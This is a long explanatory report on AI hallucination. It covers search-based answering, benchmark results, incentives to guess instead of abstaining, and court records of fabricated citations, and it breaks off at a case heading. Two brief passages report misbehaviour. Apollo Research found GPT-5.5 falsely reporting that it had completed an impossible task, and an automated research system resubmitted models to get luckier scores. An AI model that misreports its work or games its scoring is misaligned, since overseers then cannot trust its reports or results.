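Web search already works well for short questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5's reasoning version got 95.1% of SimpleQA right with web search. About 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are probably wrong, so there was little room to score higher. Search has helped much less with long answers that cite their sources.

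### From query to citation

The usual method is called retrieval-augmented generation. It has four steps:

1. The model turns the user's question into a search query.
2. A search engine finds pages, and the software selects passages from them.
3. The software adds these passages to the model's input, and the model writes an answer.
4. The system attaches citations to the claims in the answer.

Nothing forces the model to stick to the passages. It can misread them or fill gaps from memory.

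Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above its search results, show how each step can fail. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a New York Times article syndicated in the Miami Herald, gives several examples. One overview said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but it became one in 1986. The overview cited a Facebook page that didn't mention the date, a travel blog that was vague about it, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. The search had found poor sources, and the model picked the wrong year.

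Sometimes the search succeeds but the model misreads the result. Google's system found the website of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which lists Yo-Yo Ma among its members, but its overview claimed there was no record of his induction. Another overview denied that the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, directly above a news story about his death.

A source can also be false. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post claiming he had won a hot-dog-eating championship that he had made up. A day later, Google's overview named him first among technology journalists known for competitive eating. The overview matched the post, so avoiding the error would have required evidence that the post was unreliable, not a more accurate reading of it.

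### How accurate Google's answers are

At the newspaper's request, the AI start-up Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches using questions from SimpleQA. The overviews were accurate 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google upgraded the underlying model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. In Google's tests, Gemini 3 without search gave incorrect information 28% of the time. If the questions were similar, search removed about two thirds of the errors.

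FACTS, a set of factual tests from Google, shows a similar gap. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% on questions answered from memory and 73.2% on questions answered with search, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. The two parts use different questions, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much search helped.

Google objected, fairly, that SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't resemble what people search for. Mistakes in the answer key could account for up to a third of the 9% error rate, and OpenAI wrote the questions to be difficult, so overviews are probably wrong less often in ordinary use. The Miami Herald article's estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour applies the SimpleQA error rate to everyday searches, so it is probably too high.

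Oumi also examined whether the cited pages supported the overviews. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, gives results for the 1,609 searches in the second round where Oumi could retrieve all the cited passages. About 91% of these overviews answered the question correctly, but only 39% were correct and had a source for every claim. The sources supported 67% of the individual claims.

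The other third of the claims may have been true. Google's system may have taken a fact from a page it didn't link to, or from another part of a page it did link to, and Oumi couldn't see what text the model had received. Still, someone who clicked on the links to check these claims would not have found support for them.

Answers also became less well supported as accuracy improved. On the 158 questions where Oumi could compare the two versions directly, wrong answers fell from 11% to 6%, but correct answers with at least one unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56% of all overviews. The newspaper presents 37% and 56% as shares of the correct answers only, but those shares would be 42% and 60%. The sample is small, and the judge was Oumi's own model, which staff checked by hand on only 25 accurate overviews. Still, the change suggests that a product can become more accurate and harder to check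 at the same time.

### HalluHard

In early 2026, researchers at EPFL in Lausanne, the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems published a more demanding test, HalluHard. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each about legal cases, scientific research and medical guidelines, and 200 about programming. Half of the research questions come from little-known papers with 5 to 30 citations. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, one at a time, so each conversation contains three answers. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

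In the three fields other than programming, an automatic judge extracts the claims from each answer and checks a random sample of up to five. It searches for the cited source and reads the full text where it can, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if the reference doesn't exist or has the wrong details, or if the source doesn't support the claim. For example, one model cited the real SimpleQA paper for the claim that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper requires questions whose answers don't change over time.

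In the programming test, the judge instead marks a whole response as a hallucination if it tries to install, import or call something that doesn't exist. The overall average therefore mixes error rates per claim with an error rate per response.

| Hallucination rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
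| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Opus 4.5's average error rate, but Opus 4.5 made slightly more programming errors with search, and GPT-5.2 made slightly more legal ones. The rates without search are less relevant to real products, because they come from asking a model to cite and describe documents from memory.

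On the research questions, search reduced Opus 4.5's faulty references from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims, and claims that the cited source didn't support from 83.9% to 29.5%. These figures overlap, since a source that doesn't exist can't support a claim. A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either check, so subtracting the faulty references from the total hallucination rate leaves the claims that cite a real source and misreport it.

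| Research questions | Faulty reference | Real source, unsupported claim | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |

Search removed about four fifths of the faulty references for both models. It also halved the share of Opus 4.5's claims that misreported a real source, but hardly changed that share for GPT-5.2. This comparison is a little unfair to GPT-5.2, which cited many more real sources with search and so had more chances to misreport them. Even so, when GPT-5.2 had search and cited a real source, the source failed to support the claim about half the time.

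Fan and colleagues suggest that this happened because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude relied more on encyclopaedic pages that it could read. A model that has seen only a title and a search snippet has to guess what the rest of the paper says. Developers should be able to make PDFs readable to models well before 2031.

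More reasoning reduced hallucination less reliably. On the legal questions without search, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with low effort, 33.5% with medium and 25.7% with high. Models that reason more tend to write longer answers with more claims, which gives them more chances to be wrong.

These rates have a wide margin of error. In a check of only ten answers, all to research questions, the judge agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, and the two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%. The models date from late 2025, and closed-book scores have improved greatly since then, so 30% is probably too high for the best products now.

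HalluHard's questions are also much harder than most of what people ask. On LongFact, an older test of long answers about well-documented topics, the GPT-5 models had hallucination rates of around 1% even without browsing. Whether products are close to substantial elimination therefore depends largely on which test is more like ordinary use.

### Legal databases and supplied documents

Companies sometimes restrict search to a collection they trust. The best-known test of this approach is Magesh and colleagues' 2025 study of legal research tools, which also supplied most of HalluHard's legal questions. It found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, although they searched professional legal databases. Those products are now old, so the result is mainly of historical interest. HalluHard's legal rates of 33% and 36% with search can't show whether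 such tools have improved since then, because they are rates per claim on a different selection of questions.

Summarisation tests don't involve search. The tester gives the model a document and checks whether its summary adds or changes anything. Vectara, a company that sells search and question-answering software, runs the best-known leaderboard of this kind, on which some leading models had hallucination rates under 2% in early 2025. Vectara has since switched to a larger, harder set of documents, meant to challenge models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and to reflect complex business documents. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable, so the old rates can't be used with the new ones to measure a trend.

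The earlier scores show that models could summarise easy documents with few errors. But true statements that aren't in the document also count as errors, and people disagree about borderline cases, so it would be hard to demonstrate an error rate of zero even if a model achieved it.

### Errors across a long report

Even a low error rate per claim matters in a long report. If each claim has an independent 1% chance of being false, a report with 50 claims has about a 39% chance of containing at least one false claim (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Reducing that chance to 1% would require an error rate of about 0.02% per claim, or one in 5,000.

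Errors are unlikely to be independent, because claims often share a source. Suppose a model writes a report with five claims from each of ten sources, and has a 1% chance of misreading each source so badly that all five claims are false. The error rate per claim is still 1%, but the chance of any error in the report is about 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰), compared with about 40% if the errors were independent. Each report with an error contains at least five false claims. HalluHard provides some evidence of such clustering, since 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in a conversation's first answer reappeared in later answers.

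If a second pass to check the report finds and removes 80% of the false claims, the error rate per claim falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the chance of at least one error in the 50-claim report falls from 39% to about 10%, again assuming that errors are independent. The benefit is smaller if the checker makes the same mistakes as the writer, which is likely when the same model rereads the same misleading page.

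The best results come from checks that don't depend on a model's judgement. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether the web addresses that AI systems cite exist. It counted an address as invented if the address didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. By this measure, the ten systems tested invented between 3% and 13% of the addresses they cited.

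The worst results came from Google's deep research agent, which searches repeatedly and writes a long report. It cited an average of 113 web addresses per question, and 13.3% of them were invented. For OpenAI's equivalent, 3.5% were invented. Rao and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, although they couldn't see how it works. Any developer could impose that rule, and it would prevent invented addresses.

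The researchers then gave three models a tool that tests links and let them correct their own answers. Broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The final rates are slightly too low. The paper classes 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links as probably invented, which is inconsistent with only 0.6% being broken. The tool couldn't classify 10% to 20% of links, often because websites blocked it. In a sample of these unclassified links, 11% were inaccessible, which suggests that another 1% or 2% of all links were broken.

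The tool didn't help every model. The much smaller GPT-5 nano kept producing web addresses that the tool had already flagged, in one case through 14 rounds of correction. Even when a link works, the page may not support the claim.

Checking whether a reference is accurate is harder than checking a link. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests 13 programs that look for fabricated or incorrect citations and finds that they wrongly flag between 4.3% and 70.2% of valid ones. In a report with 49 valid citations and one false one, the program with the lowest rate would flag about two valid citations, and the program with the highest would flag about 34. The second program would save little work if a person had to review every flag.

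Checking the content is harder still. In HalluHard, two postgraduate students took around ten hours to check about 120 claims from ten answers, because they had to understand the papers first. Few users will do that, so models will have to do most of the checking. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) reports that web search made five Qwen3 models better at detecting and correcting hallucinations, and usually helped more than explicit reasoning. The benefit depended on what the search found and how well the model used it, so a checker can fail for the same reasons as the system it checks.

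### Agents that report work they did not do

Users can't use search to check whether an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, has done the work it reports. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, gave OpenAI's models an impossible programming task. GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing it in 29% of attempts, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*.

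The 29% figure comes from one task designed to tempt a model into a false report, so it is weak evidence of how often agents misreport ordinary work. The result does show that false reporting can get worse from one model to the next while general ability improves. OpenAI's hallucination rates may not include such reports, but users who believe them are still misinformed.

To catch these errors, the software around an agent can record every command and file, and a separate program can compare that record with the agent's report or run the tests again. This should work well for checking a claim such as "all the tests passed". It works less well for "I read all 40 documents carefully", because the record can show that the agent opened the documents but not whether it took account of them.

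### What search can and can't remove

Search is most effective against invented papers and court cases, the fabrications that made hallucination notorious. A simple program can confirm that a reference exists without analyzing its content, and a product can hide any reference that fails this check. Invented references are unlikely to still be common in leading products in 2031.

False descriptions of real sources will be harder to remove. Fan and colleagues expect that more computation and better reading of the underlying documents will fix them, and the PDF problem supports their view. But checking the content requires the same reading skills that failed originally, and Oumi's comparison shows that a company can improve its answers without improving how well the sources support them. Planted or mistaken pages are a separate problem, because a model can report them accurately and still mislead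 the user.

They are more pessimistic about obscure facts, because new ones keep appearing. That seems too pessimistic for published facts, since a model can use search to find things that were not in its training text. The difficult cases are those where the search finds nothing useful.

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, the researchers asked models short questions about invented artworks and papers, and about real but obscure ones. The models abstained more often on the invented items and tended to guess about the obscure ones, possibly because they had seen traces of them in training. A search that returns a few loosely related pages could similarly give a model enough information to make a plausible guess but not enough to answer correctly. The product then avoids a false answer only if the model abstains.

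## Experiments on why models guess and on training them to abstain

Kalai and colleagues argue that models often guess when they should abstain because developers compare them on tests that give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know."

### The arithmetic of guessing

If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, an answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining, even when *p* is tiny. For example, a model that guesses a person's birthday at random earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

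A penalty for wrong answers changes the sum. If a wrong answer costs *L* points, the expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L* ÷ (1 + *L*). An examiner who wants answers only above some confidence *t* can therefore set the penalty *L* at *t* ÷ (1 − *t*). The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2 points for 75%, while the version in *Nature* uses 3.) Some exams for people have long worked this way, including India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine and earlier versions of the American SAT.

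Kalai and colleagues also want examiners to use an "open rubric", which states the penalty for wrong answers in the question. If the penalty is hidden, the ranking of models depends on its severity, with a mild penalty favoring models that guess more and a harsh one favoring those that abstain more. Stating the penalty lets a model adjust when it answers, so a single model can be the best at every threshold.

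The table shows how much the penalty matters by applying four penalties to OpenAI's SimpleQA results for gpt-5-thinking-mini (22% right, 26% wrong) and o4-mini (24% right, 75% wrong). Neither model was told about any penalty before it answered.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | A model that always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 22 | 24 | 0 |
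| 1 | 50% | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −56 | −201 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −212 | −651 | 0 |

o4-mini wins only if mistakes are almost free. The newer model overtakes it once a wrong answer costs more than about 0.04 points. But once a wrong answer costs more than about 0.85 points, even the newer model would have done better to abstain on everything.

For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA again on GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, with and without an instruction always to make a best guess. Without the instruction, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. With it, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, while o4-mini hardly changed. GPT-5-mini could therefore answer slightly more questions correctly than o4-mini, and had scored lower without the instruction because it abstained more often.

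These figures also show that GPT-5-mini had abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. The instruction made it answer another 62% of the questions, but its score rose by only 5.8 points, so about 9% of the extra answers were right. When it was free to abstain, 43% of its answers were right, though that still left more than half wrong.

### What happened when models knew the penalty

In February 2026, the same researchers tested four leading models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tried a simple remedy: the model answers each question twice, and a consistency test turns some of the answers into abstentions. They published each model's accuracy and its score with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, so the difference is the share of wrong answers. The table shows each model's results before and after the consistency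 test, when the question didn't mention a penalty.

| Model | Right | Wrong (rate per question) | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The test removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude. It also removed some right answers from every model. GPT-5 lost one right answer for every four wrong ones removed, and Gemini lost one for every two. Accuracy fell by between 3 and 13 points, because it counts the lost right answers but not the drop in wrong ones. A developer whose model competes on accuracy would therefore have good reason not to adopt the test.

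The remedy improved every model's score when the question stated the penalty, even if the penalty was zero. With no penalty, the model used its second attempt to pick the better of two answers instead of abstaining. Merely mentioning a one-point penalty, without any new training, also raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

But the models didn't adjust nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four had negative scores without the consistency test. A negative score at 3 points means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, even though its instructions were to answer only if it was more than 75% sure. The models partly followed the instruction to be careful, but they overestimated how often they were right.

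Even after the consistency test, the models were wrong on 13% to 37% of the questions they answered. SimpleQA is deliberately difficult and the models had no search, so these rates are far above what users of a full product would see. The experiment is better evidence that an easy improvement was available, and that accuracy scores discouraged companies from making it, than of how often users encounter errors.

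### Whether the scoring has changed

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks from popular leaderboards, covering science, mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so "I don't know" could score lower than an answer containing hallucinations.

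Two months after OpenAI published the argument, Artificial Analysis launched Omniscience, a separate test of knowledge and hallucination whose net score penalises wrong answers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Kalai and colleagues cite, also uses a net score of this kind. But Kalai and colleagues argue that a few such tests have little effect when hundreds of others reward guessing, and they want the main tests of programming and mathematics to change too. In *Nature* in April 2026, they still described scoring by accuracy alone as prevalent.

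The *Nature* paper acknowledges a drawback to changing those tests. Real users rarely say how confident an answer must be. A model could learn to be cautious only when a question mentions a penalty and to guess the rest of the time.

It is also uncertain how much of the guessing the scoreboards cause. The experiments show that accuracy scores penalize caution, but not that developers trained their models to guess for that reason. OpenAI moved from o4-mini to a small GPT-5 model that abstained on half of SimpleQA's questions, while the main benchmarks still gave no credit for abstaining. So a company can train a model to be more cautious without waiting for the scoreboards to change, though it may have to accept a slightly lower accuracy score.

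### Signs that a model lacks the answer

Training a model to abstain works only as well as the model can separate what it knows from what it doesn't, and even a well-calibrated model may do this poorly. Suppose two models each get 60 of 100 questions right. One gives every answer 60% confidence, while the other gives 98% confidence to 60 of its answers and 3% to the other 40. Both are perfectly calibrated, but if they must be 90% sure to answer, the first answers nothing, while the second answers 60 questions and gets about one wrong.

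OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4's calibration are therefore weaker evidence than Raza Habib hoped in 2024. They didn't show that the base model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well enough for it to answer most questions with few errors. They also came from multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to compare four options.

Asking a model how sure it is has often worked badly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, models must state their confidence in each answer, and most of those tested by the time of the *Nature* paper had calibration errors above 70%. Kalai and colleagues add that even a perfect calibration score wouldn't prove that a model had stopped hallucinating. A model that was always wrong and always gave 0% confidence would have no calibration error.

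Another approach is to ask the same question several times. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues described one such method, semantic entropy, in *Nature* in 2024. It groups the answers by meaning, so "Born in 1970" and "his birth year was 1970" count as the same answer, and measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. If *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*, the entropy is −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Adam Kalai would give an entropy of ln 3, or about 1.1, while three identical answers would give zero. The method can't detect a false answer that the model repeats every time.

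Some researchers have also identified groups of components inside models that detect whether a name is familiar, and found that a model can hallucinate when this detection misfires. A half-familiar name is then more likely to cause a hallucination than a completely unknown one, which would fit the tendency of models on HalluHard to guess about obscure papers and abstain on invented ones. Kalai and colleagues similarly argue that more knowledge can make abstention harder. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can easily abstain, whereas one with a little has to estimate whether it has enough to answer.

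### The commit-abstain circuit

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied why a model answers a question even when it contains a sign that it can't. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families, on 1,000 questions from each of three sets. One set included questions with no definitive answer, another paired questions with passages that might not contain the answer, and the third had questions that required several documents, one of which could be missing.

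Just before the model produced its first token, the researchers took its score for the most likely token that would begin an answer and subtracted its score for the most likely token that would begin an abstention, such as "I don't know". A positive difference predicts that the model will answer. This prediction matched what the model did 97.6% of the time.

When an answerable question was paired with an unanswerable one, the difference was smaller for the unanswerable question about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But the difference was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, which the models answered when they should have declined. That share ranged from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model.

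To find which components were responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each attention head and each of the other main processing blocks. Without changing the model itself, they trained the gates to favour answering on answerable questions and abstaining on the rest. They then added pressure to open all the gates and, in a separate run, to close them all. Most gates gave way, but those on a median of 5.2% of the components did not. The researchers call these components the circuit.

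Components that favour answering were mostly in earlier layers, and those that favour abstaining came later. In a typical failure, the preference for answering builds up through most of the network and the late correction is too small to reverse it.

The researchers then changed the strength of these components:

- When they switched off the abstaining components, 17.1% of decisions flipped from abstaining to answering, and 7.8% flipped the other way.
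- When they amplified the abstaining components up to threefold, answers to unanswerable questions fell from 29.6% to 19.7%. Refusals of answerable questions rose from 32.0% to 41.5%.
- Amplifying them a thousandfold still didn't stop the model from answering some unanswerable questions.
- When they switched off the answering components, the models became worse at telling the two kinds of question apart, and 31.7% of decisions flipped from abstaining to answering. These components evidently do more than push the model to answer.

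The amplification result is discouraging for anyone hoping to fix hallucination by making a model more cautious. Amplification removed about ten false answers per hundred unanswerable questions but added about ten needless refusals per hundred answerable ones.

A small separate network did better. It read 16 to 64 of the circuit's components and decided whether the model should answer. It was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the models themselves. Needless refusals fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. The published averages imply that about half the questions were unanswerable, and if so, answers to unanswerable questions fell only from 29.6% to about 25%. Most of the gain therefore came from answering more of the answerable questions. A stricter threshold could further reduce false answers, but it would also increase needless refusals.

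The improvement carried over to new questions but was smaller. On two question sets not used to train it, the small network beat the models' own decisions in every comparison, by an average of 6.9 points. These comparisons included two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, for which the researchers had located the circuit again. On one set, SelfAware, the network was still wrong on 20% to 27% of decisions, depending on the model. In the original experiments, semantic entropy did little better than chance at spotting unanswerable questions, but its inventors designed it to detect unreliable answers, so this test puts it at a disadvantage.

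Nguyen and colleagues studied only questions that can't be answered from the information available, or at all, so their experiment doesn't cover false answers to answerable questions, such as a wrong date for a real court case. The models they tested are also much smaller than the leading ones. The experiment explains some hallucinations and shows that models have more information about their own limits than they use, but it doesn't show that using this information would be enough to make errors very rare.

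### Training models to be more careful

Developers can try to fill gaps in a model's knowledge by training it on the missing facts. But Kalai and colleagues cite experiments by Gekhman and colleagues in which simple training on new information reduced hallucination at first and later increased it. Training a model to respond differently when it lacks a fact is a separate task, and recent work suggests that AI systems can do some of it themselves.

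*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a system built at Anthropic in which Claude Opus 4.8 does the research. Five copies work on one fault in a smaller model. Each copy reads the literature, proposes a training method and writes the code, then trains the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scores the result, and the copies share their findings and try again, for up to 48 hours. They are not allowed to take answers from a stronger model or use the test questions.

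The system worked on ten faults. One, hallucination, was defined narrowly as making claims that a supplied document doesn't support. Another, concealing uncertainty, meant answering confidently instead of signalling ignorance. Fabrication wasn't listed separately. An invented court case could count as either fault, depending on whether the model had documents, but success on these tests wouldn't show that a model had stopped inventing cases.

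A method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. For example, training that raises a model from 60% to 80% on a test closes half of the gap to 100%. For each fault, the researchers took the geometric mean of the scores on three to five tests, so a method that failed to improve one test scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

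For all ten faults, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a test that the system had not used before. The gains also appeared in larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the original. To correct one of the faults, concealing uncertainty, the system first trained models on good example answers, then switched to training them to prefer better answers over worse ones, which worked better. Across all the faults, 74% of the methods used text written by the target model itself. A model can therefore improve without a stronger model to imitate, which fits the evidence that it already has some of the information it needs.

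An improvement can still fall far short of a fix, however. In comparisons on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, the complete system closed only 23% to 29% of the gap, though this doesn't measure progress on hallucination, which is a different fault. The general capability checks also don't show how many answerable questions a model would decline after being trained to admit uncertainty.

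The system's speed is more impressive. Chen and colleagues asked 28 people with experience in AI safety research to propose methods for seven of the faults, giving each up to eight hours. The system took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human proposal, at a computing cost of about $4 an hour. The comparison favored the system, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the system's figure was the best of about 150 attempts.

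In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. It tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used only 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten faults together, compared with 72% for the fully trained version that Anthropic released.

If this kind of work scales, companies could test thousands of ideas for reducing hallucination before 2031. But it works only where a program can score the result quickly, so it suits short questions with known answers much better than long research reports, whose claims take people hours to check. Chen and colleagues expect progress to slow for faults that appear only during tasks lasting days. They also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive later training on other tasks. If that training rewards correct answers but not abstaining, it could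 teach the model to guess again.

The system broke the rules in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result, but an automated researcher that optimises a hallucination score needs supervision for the same reason as a model that optimises an accuracy score.

### Confident answers, cost and invention

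Companies may have commercial reasons to let their models do some guessing. A user notices at once when a chatbot declines to answer, but notices a false answer only by checking it. A company that trains its model on users' immediate ratings could therefore teach it to guess instead of abstaining. WildBench's instructions have the same bias, since they rank an unhelpful reply below a helpful one with errors.

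A stated policy does little to protect against this. By September 2025, OpenAI had already stated in its published model guidelines that admitting uncertainty is better than giving confident information that might be wrong, but in 2026 it released GPT-5.6 Sol, which hardly ever abstained on Omniscience. However, Crovitz points out that business customers insist on accuracy, and Astra's much lower rate shows that OpenAI could change course within one model generation. Commercial pressure probably won't prevent a fix, but it may well delay one in free chatbots, where a bad answer does the company less harm.

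Checking also costs money. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested a gate that blocks an answer unless it has enough support. The gate generates three answers and measures how far they agree (*A*). It then rephrases the question and compares the new answer with the original (*P*), and finds what share of the answer's main words appear in the supplied text (*C*). It blocks the answer if

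1 − (*A* + *P* + *C*) ÷ 3 > 0.55

This requires generating at least four answers where an ordinary chatbot would generate one. On 50 questions, three older OpenAI models gave answers they should have withheld in 30% to 50% of cases. The gate alone reduced this rate to 18% to 24%. A plain instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient reduced it to zero for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and to 6% for GPT-3.5-turbo. With that instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini refused one of the ten questions they could have answered.

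The gate did worst when two supplied sources disagreed. GPT-4o picked one source and repeated its answer consistently, so the gate let through 70% of these replies. The gate clearly outperformed the instruction only with GPT-3.5-turbo, on another 100 questions without any documents. The instruction made that model abstain on 62 of them, and the gate made it abstain on all 100. However, Hintsanen counted every answer in this second test as a hallucination, even a true one, so a program that refused every question would have scored 100%.

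Kalai and colleagues spent $2,779 on their experiment with four models. If they ran every question under all five scoring conditions, this comes to about three cents per question for two answers and the check. A law firm could easily afford that, but it would be expensive for a free service with hundreds of millions of users. Developers could reduce the cost by checking only risky claims, such as names, dates and citations. The small network that Nguyen and colleagues trained would cost even less, because it reads activity that the model has already produced and gives its result before the model writes the first word.

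Fiction and brainstorming are not hallucinations if the model doesn't present them as fact, so in principle a model could be trained never to be wrong without losing its ability to invent, as some people worry it would. The GPT-5-mini experiment suggests that there need not be much conflict in practice. The model abstained on 63.2% of questions by default and on 1.5% when told always to guess, so it could still speculate when asked. Those were factual questions, and the result may not hold for stories or scientific hypotheses, but a developer can evidently make how often a model abstains depend on what the user asks for.

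It is hard to decide when a model should abstain on ordinary questions where the user doesn't indicate how sure the answer must be. Someone who asks when a local museum opened may want the date for a pub quiz or for a plaque. The developer has to choose one confidence threshold for everyone, and a threshold strict enough for the plaque will leave more quiz players without an answer.

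## Errors recorded in courts, newsrooms and workplaces

When people rely on a false answer without checking it, it can end up in a court filing, a consultant's report or a news summary. Public records of these mistakes show what happens when people use complete products, which benchmarks don't show. But it is hard to calculate an error rate from these records because nobody counts the answers that caused no trouble.

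### Charlotin's database of court decisions

Damien Charlotin, who teaches law and AI in Paris, began collecting court decisions about hallucinated material in April 2025. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, normally includes a case only if a court or tribunal has found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated content, usually a fabricated citation. An opponent's accusation isn't enough, although Charlotin makes a few exceptions. The database therefore misses false citations that no judge noticed or mentioned.

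The researcher profiled in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. His coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get.

The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* put the total at 129 in about mid-2025. By November 2026 it had grown to 2,334. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports that courts in the United States alone dealt with 526 cases in 2025 and 574 in the first half of 2026.

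A press figure of 1,598 US cases by June 2026 is too high and is probably a worldwide count. *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) gives a worldwide total of 1,545 on 4 June. The software vendor Vaquill (2026) found 1,492 US cases in the database four months later.

Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." About 633,000 civil cases were pending in US federal courts in 2025, according to Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* Even if all 574 cases from the first half of 2026 had been among them, they would be fewer than one in a thousand. That share counts only lawsuits in which a judge caught the problem, so it is weak evidence of how often AI tools give lawyers false citations.

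### Whether the number of cases is falling

The total is still growing, but the number of new cases per quarter may be falling. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools.

Some of the fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. The database has 2,334 cases, 117 of them from the fourth quarter, which leaves 2,217 from before October. On 10 October it listed only 2,184 in total, so he must have added at least 33 older cases after that date. The same happened after the first quarter. The database now has 1,406 cases from before April, but a copy of his page from 25 April listed 1,352, so he added at least 54 of them later. The third quarter is only 59 cases below the second, and late additions on this scale could remove most of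 that gap.

British records don't show a fall so far. The barrister Matthew Lee tracks confirmed and suspected false citations in the UK. His count was 76 in early September 2026 (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and 100 eight weeks later (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). The 24 added cases may include old ones he had only just found.

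### Mata v. Avianca

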